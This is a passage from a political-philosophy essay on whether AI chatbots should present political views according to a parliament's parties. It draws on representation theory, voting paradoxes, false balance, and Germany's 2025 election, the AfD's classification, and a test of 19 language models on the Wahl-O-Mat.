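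Fisher and colleagues defended the second claim when they argued that the political spectrum has no neutral point. It also applies to the parliamentary proposal, because a developer who takes views from parties, rather than from opinion polls or a panel of experts, favours the people whom parties serve well. Sorensen and colleagues accept that pluralism in general may never be completely neutral, but they think it can still be fairer than a single answer. Likewise, someone defending a parliament as the standard can show at most that it is fairer than the alternatives.

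### What an election authorises

A developer could answer the third claim by saying that its customers can leave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* lists this pressure, which it calls market accountability, among the ways people can restrain organisations they did not elect. But it works only if users notice that something is wrong. A reader who believed the false consensus on school vouchers in the Swiss example would have had no reason to switch chatbots.

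Voting can confer legitimacy in a way that markets don't. Gabriel argues that a well-justified principle may still lack legitimacy, and that a vote can supply it by showing that people have actively endorsed the principle. He thinks technologies that make decisions on a national or international scale may need this kind of endorsement. Political parties seem to have it, because they publish programmes, their members vote on the record, and they lose seats when they are unpopular.

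Voters, however, elected people to pass laws and control the government for a few years. They did not vote on whether the same parties should set the range of opinion in a chatbot. Gabriel also denies that governing a territory gives anyone the right to determine how AI is used there, since some governments oppress people. The fourth claim therefore fails for a parliament without free elections or an opposition.

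Even in a democracy, the principles of representative government count against treating the views held in parliament as the limit of acceptable opinion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the French political theorist Bernard Manin found four principles in every such government, one of which is that citizens may express political wishes without those in power controlling what they say. Freedom of speech would be worth little if it covered only opinions that some member of parliament already held. Similarly, few people would want a public library to stock only books that agree with a party in parliament.

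The argument does support a weaker conclusion, that a model discussing a country's politics should be able to state each seated party's positions correctly. Those positions are the most likely to become law, and people voted for them knowing roughly what they were. This does not justify leaving out a view only because it has no seats behind it. A parliament could supply the missing authorisation by passing a law that makes its own parties the standard, but a majority would then be writing the rules under which its opponents reach the public.

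### Standing for a party and acting for it

It is also unclear whether a model that voices a party's position represents the party in any sense relevant to elections. Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the usual starting point in this field, distinguishes four views of representation. The table follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of these views and applies each to a chatbot.

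| Pitkin's view | What it asks | A chatbot that voices a party's position |
|---|---|---|
| Formalistic | Did the represented authorise the representative, and can they hold that person to account? | No, unless the party agrees to it and can have errors corrected |
| Symbolic | Do the represented accept the representative as standing for them? | Perhaps; one would have to ask the party's members and voters |
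| Descriptive | How closely does the representative resemble the represented? | The Swiss tests measured a form of this, by comparing answers with candidates' comments |
| Substantive | Does the representative act in their interest? | No; it neither votes nor negotiates for the party |

The symbolic and descriptive views are about standing for others, and the substantive view is about acting for them. Voters give a party authority to act, but a model can at best stand for the party by resembling it. Pitkin objected that resemblance left "no room for representation as accountability". A party whose members vote badly can lose the next election. If a model misstates the party's position, the party may lose votes, but there is no penalty for the model.

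*Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation*, by Fossen, makes a similar distinction using the logical form of each relation. Acting for someone involves two terms (*x* represents *y*), while portraying someone involves three (*x* represents *y* as *z*). A chatbot might portray the Swiss People's Party as opposed to immigration, or as a defender of farmers and direct democracy. Both descriptions can be accurate, and choosing between them is a political act that no voter has authorised.

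The best reply is that a model doesn't need a mandate to describe political views. Journalists describe party positions every day without asking permission, and readers judge them on accuracy. I can't get around the distinction between describing views and having a mandate to represent them, but it weakens the argument less if the model reports political views than if it impersonates the people who hold them.

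The Swiss template has the model speak as a member of the party, which encourages users to treat its words as the party's own. Anyone can check a third-person statement, such as "The Green Liberals want more state support for schools", against the party's programme.

A parliament is also an imperfect measure of public opinion because its members may see their job as using their own judgment. Edmund Burke told his voters in Bristol in 1774 that a representative owes them his judgment and betrays them if he gives it up for their opinion. Members of parliament who follow Burke will sometimes hold views that most of their supporters reject, and on his theory they are doing their job. The parliamentary spectrum then shows what politicians think after debate, which is worth knowing but differs from what the public thinks.

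### Representing discourses instead of parties

Dryzek and Niemeyer (2008), in *Discursive Representation*, suggest that institutions should represent discourses, without any link to parties and voters. They define a discourse as a shared understanding of which people and things matter in an issue, who can act, what motives they have, and which metaphors fit. They list four discourses on crime, in which it comes from disturbed individuals, rational calculation, social conditions, or offenders' having lost their place in society. The corresponding remedies are retribution, deterrence, social policy and restorative justice. A parliament with three parties might cover only two of these four discourses.

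Dryzek and Niemeyer argue that every relevant discourse should have a voice, however few people subscribe to it. The purpose of debate is to expose a proposal to criticism from all directions, and a criticism can be right even if hardly anybody makes it. Proportional representation may even harm debate. When most members of a group lean one way at the start, discussion tends to push the group further in that direction, so a debate needs strong opposing voices from the outset. In their view, existing parliaments contain discourses only unsystematically, as a by-product of elections.

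A list of discourses has a practical advantage for a chatbot that gives overviews. It would not change when a party splits, as Party B did in the earlier example, because both halves still reason in the same way.

But somebody has to draw up the list. Dryzek and Niemeyer describe one method, in which perhaps several hundred people each rank 35 to 60 statements about an issue from "most agree" to "most disagree". A statistical procedure then finds the main patterns in the rankings, and each pattern describes a discourse. A study of Russia in the late 1990s found three discourses. One favoured economic development under a disciplined autocracy. The two people who fitted it best were a student who called herself non-partisan and a construction worker who claimed not to care about politics, so party programmes would be a poor place to look for views like theirs.

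Dryzek and Niemeyer's chamber of discourses would lack a parliament's electoral mandate. They admit that their method seems to replace politics with social science and could empower an unaccountable elite of researchers. Different methods can also produce different lists of discourses. They suggest using only statements from ordinary political language, asking citizens to check the results, and letting outside groups object. These precautions are sensible, but a developer who adopted the method would again be choosing which views count, which the parliamentary proposal was meant to prevent. Dryzek and Niemeyer see their chamber as a possible complement to legislatures. A model could likewise combine the two by stating the parties' positions first and then adding lines of argument that no party uses.

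### Mouffe's case for open conflict

The Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe distrusts Rawls's hope for agreement. In *The Democratic Paradox* (2000) she argues that every political consensus excludes somebody, and that calling it reasonable hides the exclusion. She thinks conflict can't be removed from politics, but democratic institutions can tame it by turning enemies, who want to destroy each other, into adversaries, who fight each other's ideas but accept each other's right to defend them. In *On the Political* (2005) she adds that when the main parties converge on the centre, voters who want a real alternative turn to far-right populists.

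Mouffe was not writing about chatbots, but her argument supports presenting a parliament as separate, recognisable party positions rather than as a blended summary. On her view, even the better of the two Swiss summaries took the conflict out of the debate by describing it as a balance. Her argument is also a reason to worry about Berdoz and colleagues' finding that models of left-wing and right-wing candidates both tended to drift towards the other side.

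The same argument is a problem for the parliamentary standard where the parties have already converged, because a model that faithfully reproduces such a parliament will reproduce the consensus that Mouffe objects to. She also does not want every view admitted, since adversaries must share a commitment to liberty and equality even if they disagree about what these mean. Which views this excludes is itself a political dispute, so her theory explains why the boundary matters but not who should draw it.

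### When party strength misstates opinion

Even if a developer accepts the parties as the source of views, weighting each one by its votes can conceal what voters think about individual issues, because elections bundle many issues into one choice. The political scientists Douglas Rae and Hans Daudt constructed the standard example in 1976. Drutman, in *The Paradoxical Reason Republicans Win Elections Despite Unpopular Policies*, recounts that they named it after Moise Ostrogorski, who had warned in 1902 about the mischief of mixing issues in a single contest.

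Two parties, X and Y, take opposite positions on three issues, and each voter chooses the party they agree with on most issues. The cells show which party's position each group prefers.

| Group | Share of voters | Rent control | Nuclear power | Retirement age | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | X | Y | Y | Y |
| B | 20% | Y | X | Y | Y |
| C | 20% | Y | Y | X | Y |
| D | 40% | X | X | X | X |
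| **Total for X** | | **60%** | **60%** | **60%** | **40%** |

Party Y can win 60% of the vote even though 60% of voters prefer Party X's position on every issue. A model that gave party positions in proportion to votes would then defend Y's positions on rent control, nuclear power and the retirement age in 60% of conversations about each. It would misrepresent public opinion on all three issues, even though it described both parties' positions accurately.

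The gap can be wider still if voters care intensely about single issues. In Drutman's variant, groups A, B and C each agree with the winning party only on the issue that matters most to them. The party still gets 60% of the vote, though 80% of voters reject its position on each issue.

A parliament can also misrepresent voters' opinion on a single question. Nurmi (1998), in *Voting paradoxes and referenda*, imagines 100 voters and nine members of parliament. Party A has six members with 11 supporters each, of whom five favour a proposal and six oppose it. Party B has three members with 34 supporters in total, all in favour. If members follow the majority of their own supporters, parliament rejects the proposal by six votes to three, although 64 of the 100 voters want it. The parties' shares of seats almost exactly match their shares of support. The error arises because Party A's votes don't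 reflect the 30 Party A supporters who favour the proposal.

*On the Probability of the Ostrogorski Paradox* calculates that the strict version of the paradox, in which the losing side has the majority on every issue, has a probability below 2% with three issues and a large electorate, and close to zero with four. This is reassuring about elections as a whole but less so for a chatbot, because users usually ask about one issue, and a mismatch on one issue doesn't require a rare coincidence. Suppose a party wins 60% of the vote, and 70% of its voters but only 10% of the other party's voters share its view of nuclear power. Then only 46% of all voters agree with the winning party on that issue (0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 10%).

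Drutman, who advocates a multi-party system for the United States, found signs of bundling in survey data on abortion, healthcare, immigration and the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol. About 27% of the electorate agreed with the Democrats on all four issues and 15% with the Republicans, yet national elections were close. Donald Trump led Joe Biden by 70% to 4% among people who sided with the Republicans on three issues, while Biden led by only 54% to 21% among those who sided with the Democrats on three. Drutman chose the four issues, and a different set might have shown a smaller gap. He proposes more parties, so that voters can find a bundle closer to their own views. This favours using the parliamentary standard in Switzerland, which has many parties, rather than in a country with two. But even with more parties to choose from, supporters of the same party can disagree with one another.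 Barbaro, Kurella and Roth, in *Electoral outcomes versus voters’ preferences*, add that a party's electoral success does not necessarily come from greater approval of it.

It may seem simpler to give the model the majority opinion on each issue, taken from polls. Nurmi's article contains two examples that show the limits of this. In the first, five people answer three yes-or-no questions:

| Voter | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 |
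|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2 | No | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **No** | **Yes** |

Voters 1, 2 and 3 are each in the minority on two of the three issues, so a chatbot that always voiced the majority view would disagree with most of its users on most issues.

In the second example, each of three options has some claim to be what the people want. Forty per cent of voters rank them A, C, B; 35% rank them B, C, A; and 25% rank them C, B, A. Option A has the most first choices. B would win a run-off against A by 60% to 40%. C would win a direct contest against A with 60% of the vote and against B with 65%.

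The paradoxes are therefore a strong objection to presenting party strength as public opinion, but only a weak objection to reporting it as party strength. In the example above, it is true that Party Y, which has 60% of the seats, opposes rent control, whatever voters think. If a reliable poll exists, the model can add that most voters support rent control, so the user can see that the majority party and most voters disagree.

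### Views that no party holds

Sometimes all the parties in a parliament agree on a question that divides the public. Suppose every party supports membership of a military alliance, while 35% of citizens want to leave it. A model restricted to the range of views in parliament would present membership as undisputed.

The political scientist W. Lance Bennett found that the press behaves in much this way. In *Toward a Theory of Press–State Relations in the United States* (1990), he studied how the *New York Times* covered American funding for the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government in the 1980s. The paper published critical opinions while Congress was divided, but fewer once opposition in Congress collapsed, although polls still showed that most Americans opposed the funding. Bennett used the term "indexing" for journalists' practice of adjusting the range of views in the news to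 the range they find among officials. The parliamentary standard would make this practice a design rule, and it would be harder to reverse in a model, which keeps its range of views until someone retrains it, than at a newspaper, where editors can choose different sources.

Bennett thought it reasonable for journalists to give elected officials a privileged voice, except where officials shut out a stable majority of the public or where their own conduct is in doubt. A developer could adopt the same exceptions and have the model mention a view from outside parliament when polls show substantial support for it. Dryzek and Niemeyer add that parliaments are more open to outside ideas than their list of parties suggests. Under Australia's preferential voting, large parties seek second preferences from supporters of small ones, so some ideas reach parliament without a party of their own.

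A party that holds seats may also be silent on an issue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Suzanne Dovi's distinction between groups that are physically missing from a political process and those that are present but silent. For example, a party with ten seats may have no stated position on how to regulate embryo research. The model should then report that it has found none. If it infers a position from the party's other positions, as the Swiss model was trained to do for questions it had not seen, it should label the answer a guess.

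### Residents without a vote

More than a quarter of Switzerland's permanent residents are foreign nationals, who cannot vote in national elections. They pay taxes, live under parliament's laws and can use the same chatbots as citizens. Children have no vote in any country. If the reason for using a parliament is that no one should impose views on people who never agreed to them, people without a vote can fairly object that they had no say in choosing that parliament.

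Some parties speak up for non-citizens, but a party that depends on citizens' votes will do so only as far as its voters allow. Dryzek and Niemeyer report that the political theorist Dennis Thompson proposed something more direct, a "tribune for non-citizens" who would speak in one country's politics for people elsewhere whom its policies affect. They note that the countries that most need a tribune would be the least willing to have one. A model can include these views more easily than a legislature can, because doing so takes no seat from anybody. When asked about naturalisation rules, it can state the parties' positions and then report what named migrants' associations want. But the associations are unelected, and someone must still choose which ones to include.

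The objection is stronger when people use the model outside the parliament's country. Gabriel points out that AI may be hard to divide by country, much as the internet has been. A German living in Zurich who asks a chatbot about pensions could reasonably expect the views of the German parliament, the Swiss parliament, or both.

### Parties that deny established facts

A party has a mandate on what the law should be but no authority over what is true, and a model that treats the two alike produces false balance. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff's *Balance as Bias* (2004) documents this problem in journalism. It examined articles on global warming in four leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002 and found that slightly more than half gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that natural changes alone explain it. By following a professional rule of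 fairness, the reporters misinformed their readers about the science.

The definition of Overton pluralism allows the same mistake, because an answer can count as reasonable through popular support alone. Sorensen and colleagues name false balance as a risk and suggest that a model could state how much support or certainty each answer has. But support and certainty are different, and a reader could easily mistake "thirty per cent of seats", which measures support, for a measure of how likely the party is to be right.

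Separating the claim about the party from the claim about the world works better. Suppose a party says it opposes a carbon tax because human activity does not warm the climate and because the tax would hurt rural drivers. The model should report the party's position and both reasons, add that the first is false, and leave the second to the user, since how much weight rural drivers deserve is a political question.

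This works in clear cases, but in others the developer must decide when evidence is strong enough to call a claim refuted, which restores some of the discretion the parliamentary standard was meant to remove. Economists' forecasts about a minimum wage, for example, are neither settled science nor mere opinion. Corrections may also fall more often on one party than on another. If that party does make more false claims, correcting each side equally often would create a false balance. A developer can make the practice easier to defend by publishing the standard of evidence and applying it to every party's claims, including popular ones.

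### The advantage of parties already in parliament

Parties with seats in parliament tend to have more money and press attention than those without. A chatbot that mentions only the parties with seats adds to their advantage, and because its conversations are private, a new party cannot see that it has been left out. Dryzek and Niemeyer note that environmentalism and feminism entered politics in the 1960s from outside the formal institutions of the state, so a model aligned to the parliaments of 1965 would have produced little about either.

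Elections bring new views into the model only slowly, because a movement has to become a party and win seats before the model reflects its views. The parties in parliament also write the electoral law, so they could make it harder for new parties to win seats and thereby narrow the range of views the model represents.

Gabriel discusses a useful test from Rawls, who proposed that people choose principles behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Someone who might turn out to support a new party with 3% in the polls would be unlikely to agree to a rule that hides it completely. They might also turn out to be a user who wants a readable answer, without several dozen registered parties listed every time. That points to a graded rule that always includes parties with seats, and includes others when they are standing in the coming election, pass some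 level of support, or have a distinct position on the question. Any such level is somewhat arbitrary, and a rule that legislators or courts set in public is easier to challenge than one a company keeps private.

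## Germany: which parties count, and in what proportion

Germany already has public rules of this kind. Election law decides which parties win seats, the Political Parties Act tells public authorities how to share services among parties, and the constitution allows one court to ban a party. A developer who wanted a model to represent the views of the German parliament could borrow from all of these. But lawmakers wrote them for other purposes, and they lead to different lists of parties.

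### The 2025 election and the 5% threshold

German voters cast two votes, one for a local candidate and one for a party. The party votes decide how many seats each party gets in the Bundestag, the federal parliament, but a party normally needs at least 5% of those votes to get any seats. The table shows the final result of the February 2025 election, from the Federal Returning Officer's *2025 Bundestag election* (2025), and each party's share of the 630 seats, calculated from that result.

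| Party | Share of votes | Seats | Share of seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDU (centre-right) | 22.6% | 164 | 26.0% |
| AfD (far right) | 20.8% | 152 | 24.1% |
| SPD (centre-left) | 16.4% | 120 | 19.0% |
| Greens | 11.6% | 85 | 13.5% |
| The Left | 8.8% | 64 | 10.2% |
| CSU (the CDU's sister party in Bavaria) | 6.0% | 44 | 7.0% |
| BSW (left-wing on the economy, against high immigration) | 4.981% | 0 | 0 |
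| FDP (economically liberal) | 4.3% | 0 | 0 |
| Free Voters | 1.5% | 0 | 0 |
| SSW (Danish and Frisian minorities) | 0.2% | 1 | 0.2% |
| 19 other parties | 2.9% | 0 | 0 |

The parties that won no seats received 13.7% of the vote, or 6,816,156 votes according to the office's working tables, *Bundestagswahl 2025, Arbeitstabellen*. About two thirds of these went to BSW and the FDP. A model aligned to the parties' seat shares therefore leaves out the choice of roughly one German voter in seven. The excluded share was about 8.7% in 2021, so it can rise by more than half from one election to the next.

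BSW missed entering the Bundestag by 9,529 votes out of some 49.6 million. With those votes it would have had about 34 seats. Its voters' combination of views is hard to find among the parties that did get in, so a few thousand votes determined whether a model aligned to the Bundestag would reflect it. The count drew objections, which the Bundestag rules on first, and a draft from its election review committee recommended rejecting them. Bundestag members therefore judge a rival party's claim to seats they would have to give up, although the Federal Constitutional Court can review their decision.

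The FDP had 91 seats after the 2021 election and none after the 2025 election. A model retrained after each election would have stopped representing the party in 2025, even though more than two million people still voted for it.

The threshold also has exceptions. In 2021 The Left won only 4.9% of the vote but received 39 seats, because the threshold does not apply to a party that wins at least three constituencies. BSW won a slightly larger share in 2025 but no seats. The SSW has a seat in the Bundestag with 0.2% of the vote because parties of national minorities are exempt.

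These rules make sense for a parliament. The usual reason for a threshold is that a parliament with many small parties struggles to form a stable government. That reason doesn't apply to a chatbot, so a developer who copies the threshold needs a different one. The obvious one is that users won't read 29 party positions. That justifies a shorter list, but it doesn't explain why the cutoff should be 5%.

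### Seats, votes or every party on the ballot

Twenty-nine parties received party votes in 2025. In the distributional design, a model gives one party's position in each reply, with frequencies that follow a fixed rule. The next table shows how often it would give the positions of some of these parties under three rules. The last of these parties, the Socialist Equality Party (SGP), won 425 votes nationwide.

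| Party | By seats | By votes | Every party equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDU | 26.0% | 22.6% | 3.4% |
| AfD | 24.1% | 20.8% | 3.4% |
| The Left | 10.2% | 8.8% | 3.4% |
| BSW | never | 5.0% | 3.4% |
| FDP | never | 4.3% | 3.4% |
| SGP | never | 0.001% | 3.4% |

Weighting parties by seats gives every party above the threshold about 1.16 times its vote share, since these parties take over the share of those below it. Weighting by votes brings back BSW and the FDP and in principle includes every party, but the SGP would then appear about once in 117,000 replies, which no user would notice.

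Treating all 29 parties equally changes the mix of replies most. The 22 parties without a seat won 13.7% of the vote but would supply three quarters of the replies. No voter saw all 29 parties on the ballot, because the CSU stands only in Bavaria and the CDU only in the rest of the country. If a model knew the user's state, it could use that state's ballot instead.

Germany has a precedent for including every party. The Wahl-O-Mat, a voting advice application run by the Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb), covered all 15 parties admitted to the 2026 state election in Saxony-Anhalt (Müller, *Wahl-O-Mat in Sachsen-Anhalt*, 2026). Two days before the vote it passed one million uses, compared with about 488,000 at the state election ten years earlier (bpb, *Wahl-O-Mat zur Landtagswahl in Sachsen-Anhalt erreicht 1 Million Nutzungen*, 2026).

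The Wahl-O-Mat can include 15 parties because nobody has to read all their positions. The user reacts to 38 statements and the software ranks the parties. A chatbot could similarly have accurate positions for every party on the ballot but present only some of them in a given answer. Its developer would then need two lists. The list of parties the model can describe should be long, since describing the SGP accurately does not disadvantage the CDU. The dispute over seats and votes is about the other list, the parties that appear when a user names none, which has to be short.

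### The intelligence service and the AfD

The harder decision about the German list concerns its second-largest party, the AfD (Alternative for Germany). The AfD began in 2013, during the eurozone crisis, as an economically liberal party critical of the euro. It later turned to migration and national identity and moved far to the right. It has sat in the Bundestag since 2017 and averaged 27.9% in national polls in early September 2026, according to *AfD wins state election in Saxony-Anhalt* (2026), a page on deutschland.de.

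Germany's domestic intelligence service, the Federal Office for the Protection of the Constitution, watches groups it suspects of working against the democratic order. On 2 May 2025 it announced that it was moving the AfD from "suspected case" to "confirmed right-wing extremist" endeavour. The Cologne Administrative Court set out the service's grounds in a press release, *Verfassungsschutz darf Alternative für Deutschland vorläufig nicht als gesichert extremistische Bestrebung einstufen* (2026). The service held that the party's prevailing idea of the German people rests on ethnicity and descent. In its view, this idea underlies continual agitation that degrades whole groups, above all migrants and Muslims, and violates their human dignity.

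The AfD sued three days later and asked for an emergency order. On 26 February 2026 the court largely granted it. Until the court rules on the main case, the service may not classify the party as confirmed extremist, treat it as such or publicly call it that.

Knauth (2026) reported in *Köln: Verhandlung über AfD-Einstufung im März* that the court was sufficiently certain that people within the AfD were working against the free democratic order, but did not find that they shaped the party enough to give it an anti-constitutional tendency overall. The service therefore still handles the AfD as a suspected case. The court plans to hear the main case from 10 March 2027, and the losing side can appeal. The service has since given the court its written reasons, according to *Verfassungsschutz begründet AfD-Einstufung vor Gericht* (2026).

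Each of the 16 states has its own service, which makes its own assessments. Saxony-Anhalt's classified the AfD's branch there as confirmed extremist in 2023. In Lower Saxony, the higher administrative court rejected the AfD's challenge to a similar upgrade, according to the Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Beschwerde von niedersächsischer AfD gegen Hochstufung erfolglos*. Bavaria's highest administrative court allowed the state service to keep the party under observation, according to *Urteil: Bayerischer Verfassungsschutz darf AfD beobachten* (2026). The official classification of the federal party therefore differs from that of some of its state branches, and both can change within months.

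None of these classifications takes away a seat or keeps a candidate off a ballot.

### Plainly, with a warning, or not at all

In its 2026 programme for Saxony-Anhalt, the AfD proposed teaching refugee children in separate classes. If a user asks a chatbot what the parties want for refugee children at school, it can report the AfD's proposal like the others, add a note about the intelligence service's assessment of the party, or leave the AfD out. Stammbach and colleagues did not face this choice because they covered only Swiss parties operating within the constitution.

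The democratic argument for stating the AfD's positions plainly is that the party is legal and more than ten million people voted for it in 2025. The practical argument should appeal even to the party's opponents, who can't argue against a proposal they have never seen or know only in a softened version. Leaving it out would mislead them about what the second-largest party in parliament would do with power. But an even tone could make a degrading proposal look like one policy option among many, particularly if the model adopts the party's vocabulary. "Remigration", for instance, is a campaign word, and a reader needs to know which people the party would make leave and by what means.

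A warning gives information that many voters would consider relevant, but it can easily be wrong. A model that learned the label in May 2025 and repeated it a year later would have been out of date, because a court had by then ordered the service not to use it. The wording would have to come from a regularly updated source and include the date, the body responsible and the state of the court case. The developer would also have to apply the same rule to any other party that the services list, on the left or the right. A warning attached to every mention of the AfD, even on unrelated subjects such as dog licences, would soon look like the developer's own opinion. It belongs in answers where the reason for it is relevant, as in the example of refugee children, because the service's complaint concerns how the party speaks of migrants.

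The case for omission starts from the German idea of a democracy that defends itself. After the Nazis used elections to reach power, the 1949 constitution let the state act against parties that aim to abolish the democratic order. On this view, a model that fluently explains such a party's programme to millions of people is helping it, and a company has no duty to help. Chantal Mouffe's condition that political adversaries must accept liberty and equality also supports omission.

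Leaving out the AfD would greatly increase the other parties' shares. Without its 152 seats, the CDU and CSU together rise from 33% of the Bundestag to 43.5%, so a model that weights parties by seats would misrepresent the parliament Germans elected. It would also omit the AfD's harmless positions along with its harmful ones. A rule about content is more precise. Germany's law against incitement to hatred applies regardless of who is speaking, so a developer can refuse to write, for any party, a passage that degrades Muslims and still report what the AfD wants to do about broadcasting fees.

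The Swiss template for answers would be a poor choice for Germany, because a model that writes as an AfD member can produce unlimited campaign texts.

### Who could exclude a party

Under the German constitution only the Federal Constitutional Court can ban a party, and only the Bundestag, the federal government or the chamber of the states can ask it to. The court has banned two parties, both in the 1950s. A ban would cost the AfD its seats, so a model that follows the parliament would drop the party without any special rule. (It should still be able to explain what the party had wanted, as a history book would.)

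Whether to start such proceedings is itself a political dispute. n-tv's *Über 1000 Juristen fordern Verbotsverfahren gegen die AfD* (2026) reports that at least 1,051 jurists demanded them in an open letter, arguing that the AfD's policies violate human dignity and the principle of democracy. Correctiv's *Debatte um AfD-Verbot* cites a May 2026 poll in which more people opposed a ban (47%) than favoured one (38%), with 15% undecided. A developer who left the AfD out today would be treating the dispute as settled in the jurists' favour.

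The intelligence service is less suited than the court to decide whether to exclude a party, because it answers to the interior ministry, which the AfD's competitors run. If its label were enough to remove a party from a chatbot, the government could shut an opposition party out of a widely used source of information without a trial. The label has been in force, suspended and in litigation within two years, which is another reason not to build a model on it.

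A private developer, like any publisher, may decide for itself which parties to include, within the law, but that freedom does not strengthen its mandate to do so. The most defensible course is probably to state a party's positions for as long as the party is legal, to report official assessments of it as assessments, and to leave exclusion to the court that can order it. This will not satisfy people who think the court acts too slowly. They may be right that it does, but the remedy is to press the three bodies that can apply for a ban, because they have to defend their choice in public.

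### Section 5 and the length of an answer

Once the list is settled, the developer has to divide the space. Section 5 of the Political Parties Act deals with a similar problem, which arises when a public authority gives parties something they all want, such as the use of a hall. The text, in an extract from TU Dresden, contains four rules:

1. The authority should treat all parties equally.
2. It may grade the amount by a party's importance, down to the minimum the party needs for the purpose.
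3. Importance depends in particular on the results of earlier elections.
4. A party strong enough to form a parliamentary group in the Bundestag must get at least half as much as any other party.

Leiden University's *Germany*, the English translation of the 1967 version, uses "must" for the authorities' duty to treat parties equally, but the German word, *sollen*, leaves room for exceptions. During a campaign, the section covers only parties that have nominated candidates. Public broadcasters follow the same idea of graded equality when they give parties free slots for election broadcasts, so a small party gets some slots, but fewer than a large one.

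A group in the Bundestag needs 5% of the members, which is 32 of 630. The CDU and CSU form one group together. To apply the rule to a chatbot, let *s* be a group's number of seats and *s*_max the number held by the largest group. Each group's weight is then

*w* = max(*s*, *s*_max / 2)

and its part of an answer of *T* words is *T* · *w* divided by the sum of all the weights. Here *s*_max is 208, so any group with fewer than 104 seats counts as if it had 104. The table applies this to an answer of 600 words about rent control and leaves out the SSW's single member. In the last column, BSW and the FDP each get a minimum of 40 words, on the assumption that this is enough for a position and one reason.

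| Group or party | Seats | Equal | Proportional | Graded, at least half | Graded, with a minimum for BSW and FDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU | 208 | 120 | 198 | 181 | 157 |
| AfD | 152 | 120 | 145 | 133 | 115 |
| SPD | 120 | 120 | 114 | 105 | 91 |
| Greens | 85 | 120 | 81 | 91 | 79 |
| The Left | 64 | 120 | 61 | 91 | 79 |
| BSW | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| FDP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

(Rounding makes some columns add up to slightly more or less than 600.)

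With proportional shares, the CDU/CSU, the largest group, gets more than three times as much text as The Left. The floor reduces this ratio to two to one and gives The Left 30 more words, mostly from the CDU/CSU and the AfD. The minimum for BSW and the FDP takes another 24 words from the CDU/CSU. Giving all 29 parties that 40-word minimum would require 1,160 words, but only 600 are available. Dividing the 600 equally would give each party about 21 words, or one sentence.

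The result depends on whether the CDU and CSU count as one party. If they were counted separately, the CSU's 44 seats would fall under the floor, and the two parties would have about 215 words between them instead of 181. With equal shares, their total would rise from 120 words to 200. Splitting the imaginary Party B had the same effect, but the CDU and CSU already exist as two parties, so a developer has to choose how to count them.

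Section 5 does not bind a private company, though it might apply to a chatbot run by a ministry or a city. It is also meant to be fair to parties, while a chatbot's answer is supposed to help the person who asked. Proportional length does little for that person, because a small party's argument about rents takes as many words to explain as a large party's, and nobody can infer from 61 words that a party has 64 seats. Writing "64 of 630 seats" after the party's name gives its exact strength in four words. Equal length with the seats stated is therefore the better format for a written overview of five groups. Grading becomes useful when the list gets longer, because it lets a model mention BSW and the FDP briefly without shortening the other parties' entries to match.

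### Saxony-Anhalt votes, and so do 19 models

Saxony-Anhalt, a state in eastern Germany, elected a new parliament on 6 September 2026. The AfD won with 43.8% of the vote, up 23 points, and the governing CDU fell to 17.2%, according to the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *2026 Saxony-Anhalt state election* (2026). The AfD took 39 of the 83 seats, three short of a majority. The CDU won 15 seats, BSW five, and the SPD, the Greens and The Left eight each. In October an AfD member became the parliament's president.

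A model that omitted the AfD would leave out 47% of this parliament's members. Section 5's floor, designed to protect smaller parties from a few large ones, also gives an odd result here if one applies it by analogy to the groups in a state parliament. Half of the AfD's 39 seats is 19.5, which is more than any other party has, so all five of the others rise to the floor. In a 600-word answer, the AfD gets about 171 words and the others get about 86 each, whether they have 15 seats or five.

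Népszava's *Balra húznak az AI-modellek* (2026) describes a test in which the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, a national newspaper, had 19 language models fill in the Wahl-O-Mat for Saxony-Anhalt before the election. The models came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Mistral and three Chinese developers. Each received the 38 statements six times in identical wording, and the newspaper scored the answers with the Wahl-O-Mat's official method. In a parliament based on those scores, the Greens would have been the largest party with 39.5%, followed by the SPD, The Left, the Free Voters and the FDP. The AfD and the CDU, which together won 61% of the real vote, would have had no seats.

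Part of this outcome comes from the counting method. Nineteen models each answered six times, which makes 114 completed questionnaires. The published figure is consistent with counting each questionnaire as one vote for the party it matches best, because 45 of 114 is 39.5%. A party that always came second would get no votes under this method.

That seems to be what happened to the CDU with Grok 4.5, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok agreed with the FDP on 82.4% of the available points and with the CDU on 81.1%. The Wahl-O-Mat gives two points for the same answer, one if only the user or only the party is neutral, and none for opposite answers, so its 38 statements are worth 76 points and the gap between the two parties was about one point. Grok's six questionnaires make up 5.3% of the 114, which was enough on its own to put the FDP over the threshold.

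The choice of parties also mattered. The models usually scored highest with small parties such as the pro-European Volt or the Animal Protection Party, but the newspaper concentrated on parties in the Bundestag or in state governments. If it had counted all 15 parties, the Greens might not have come first.

The agreement scores are more informative than the seats. Claude Sonnet 5 matched the Greens on 86.8% of the points and the AfD on 34.2%. Random answers would score about 50% against a party that takes a clear side on every statement, so this model disagreed with the AfD far more than chance would produce. Eighteen of the 19 models agreed much more with the Greens, the SPD and The Left than with other parties, and only Grok exceeded 50% with the AfD. All the models faced the same statements and scoring, so the test is good evidence that most of them lean the same way when they have to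 take a side, and that a developer can produce a model that leans differently.

The test is not evidence about voters, and the gap between 39.5% for the Greens and their real 8.9% is less meaningful than it looks, because no developer trained these models to represent Saxony-Anhalt. The test also can't show how the models answer open questions, where they are free to set out several positions, or whether rewording the statements would change their answers. Above all, it measures which party a model agrees with, while the parliamentary standard is about whether the model can say correctly what each party wants. A model that scores 34% with the AfD might describe the party's programme perfectly, and Grok might describe it badly.

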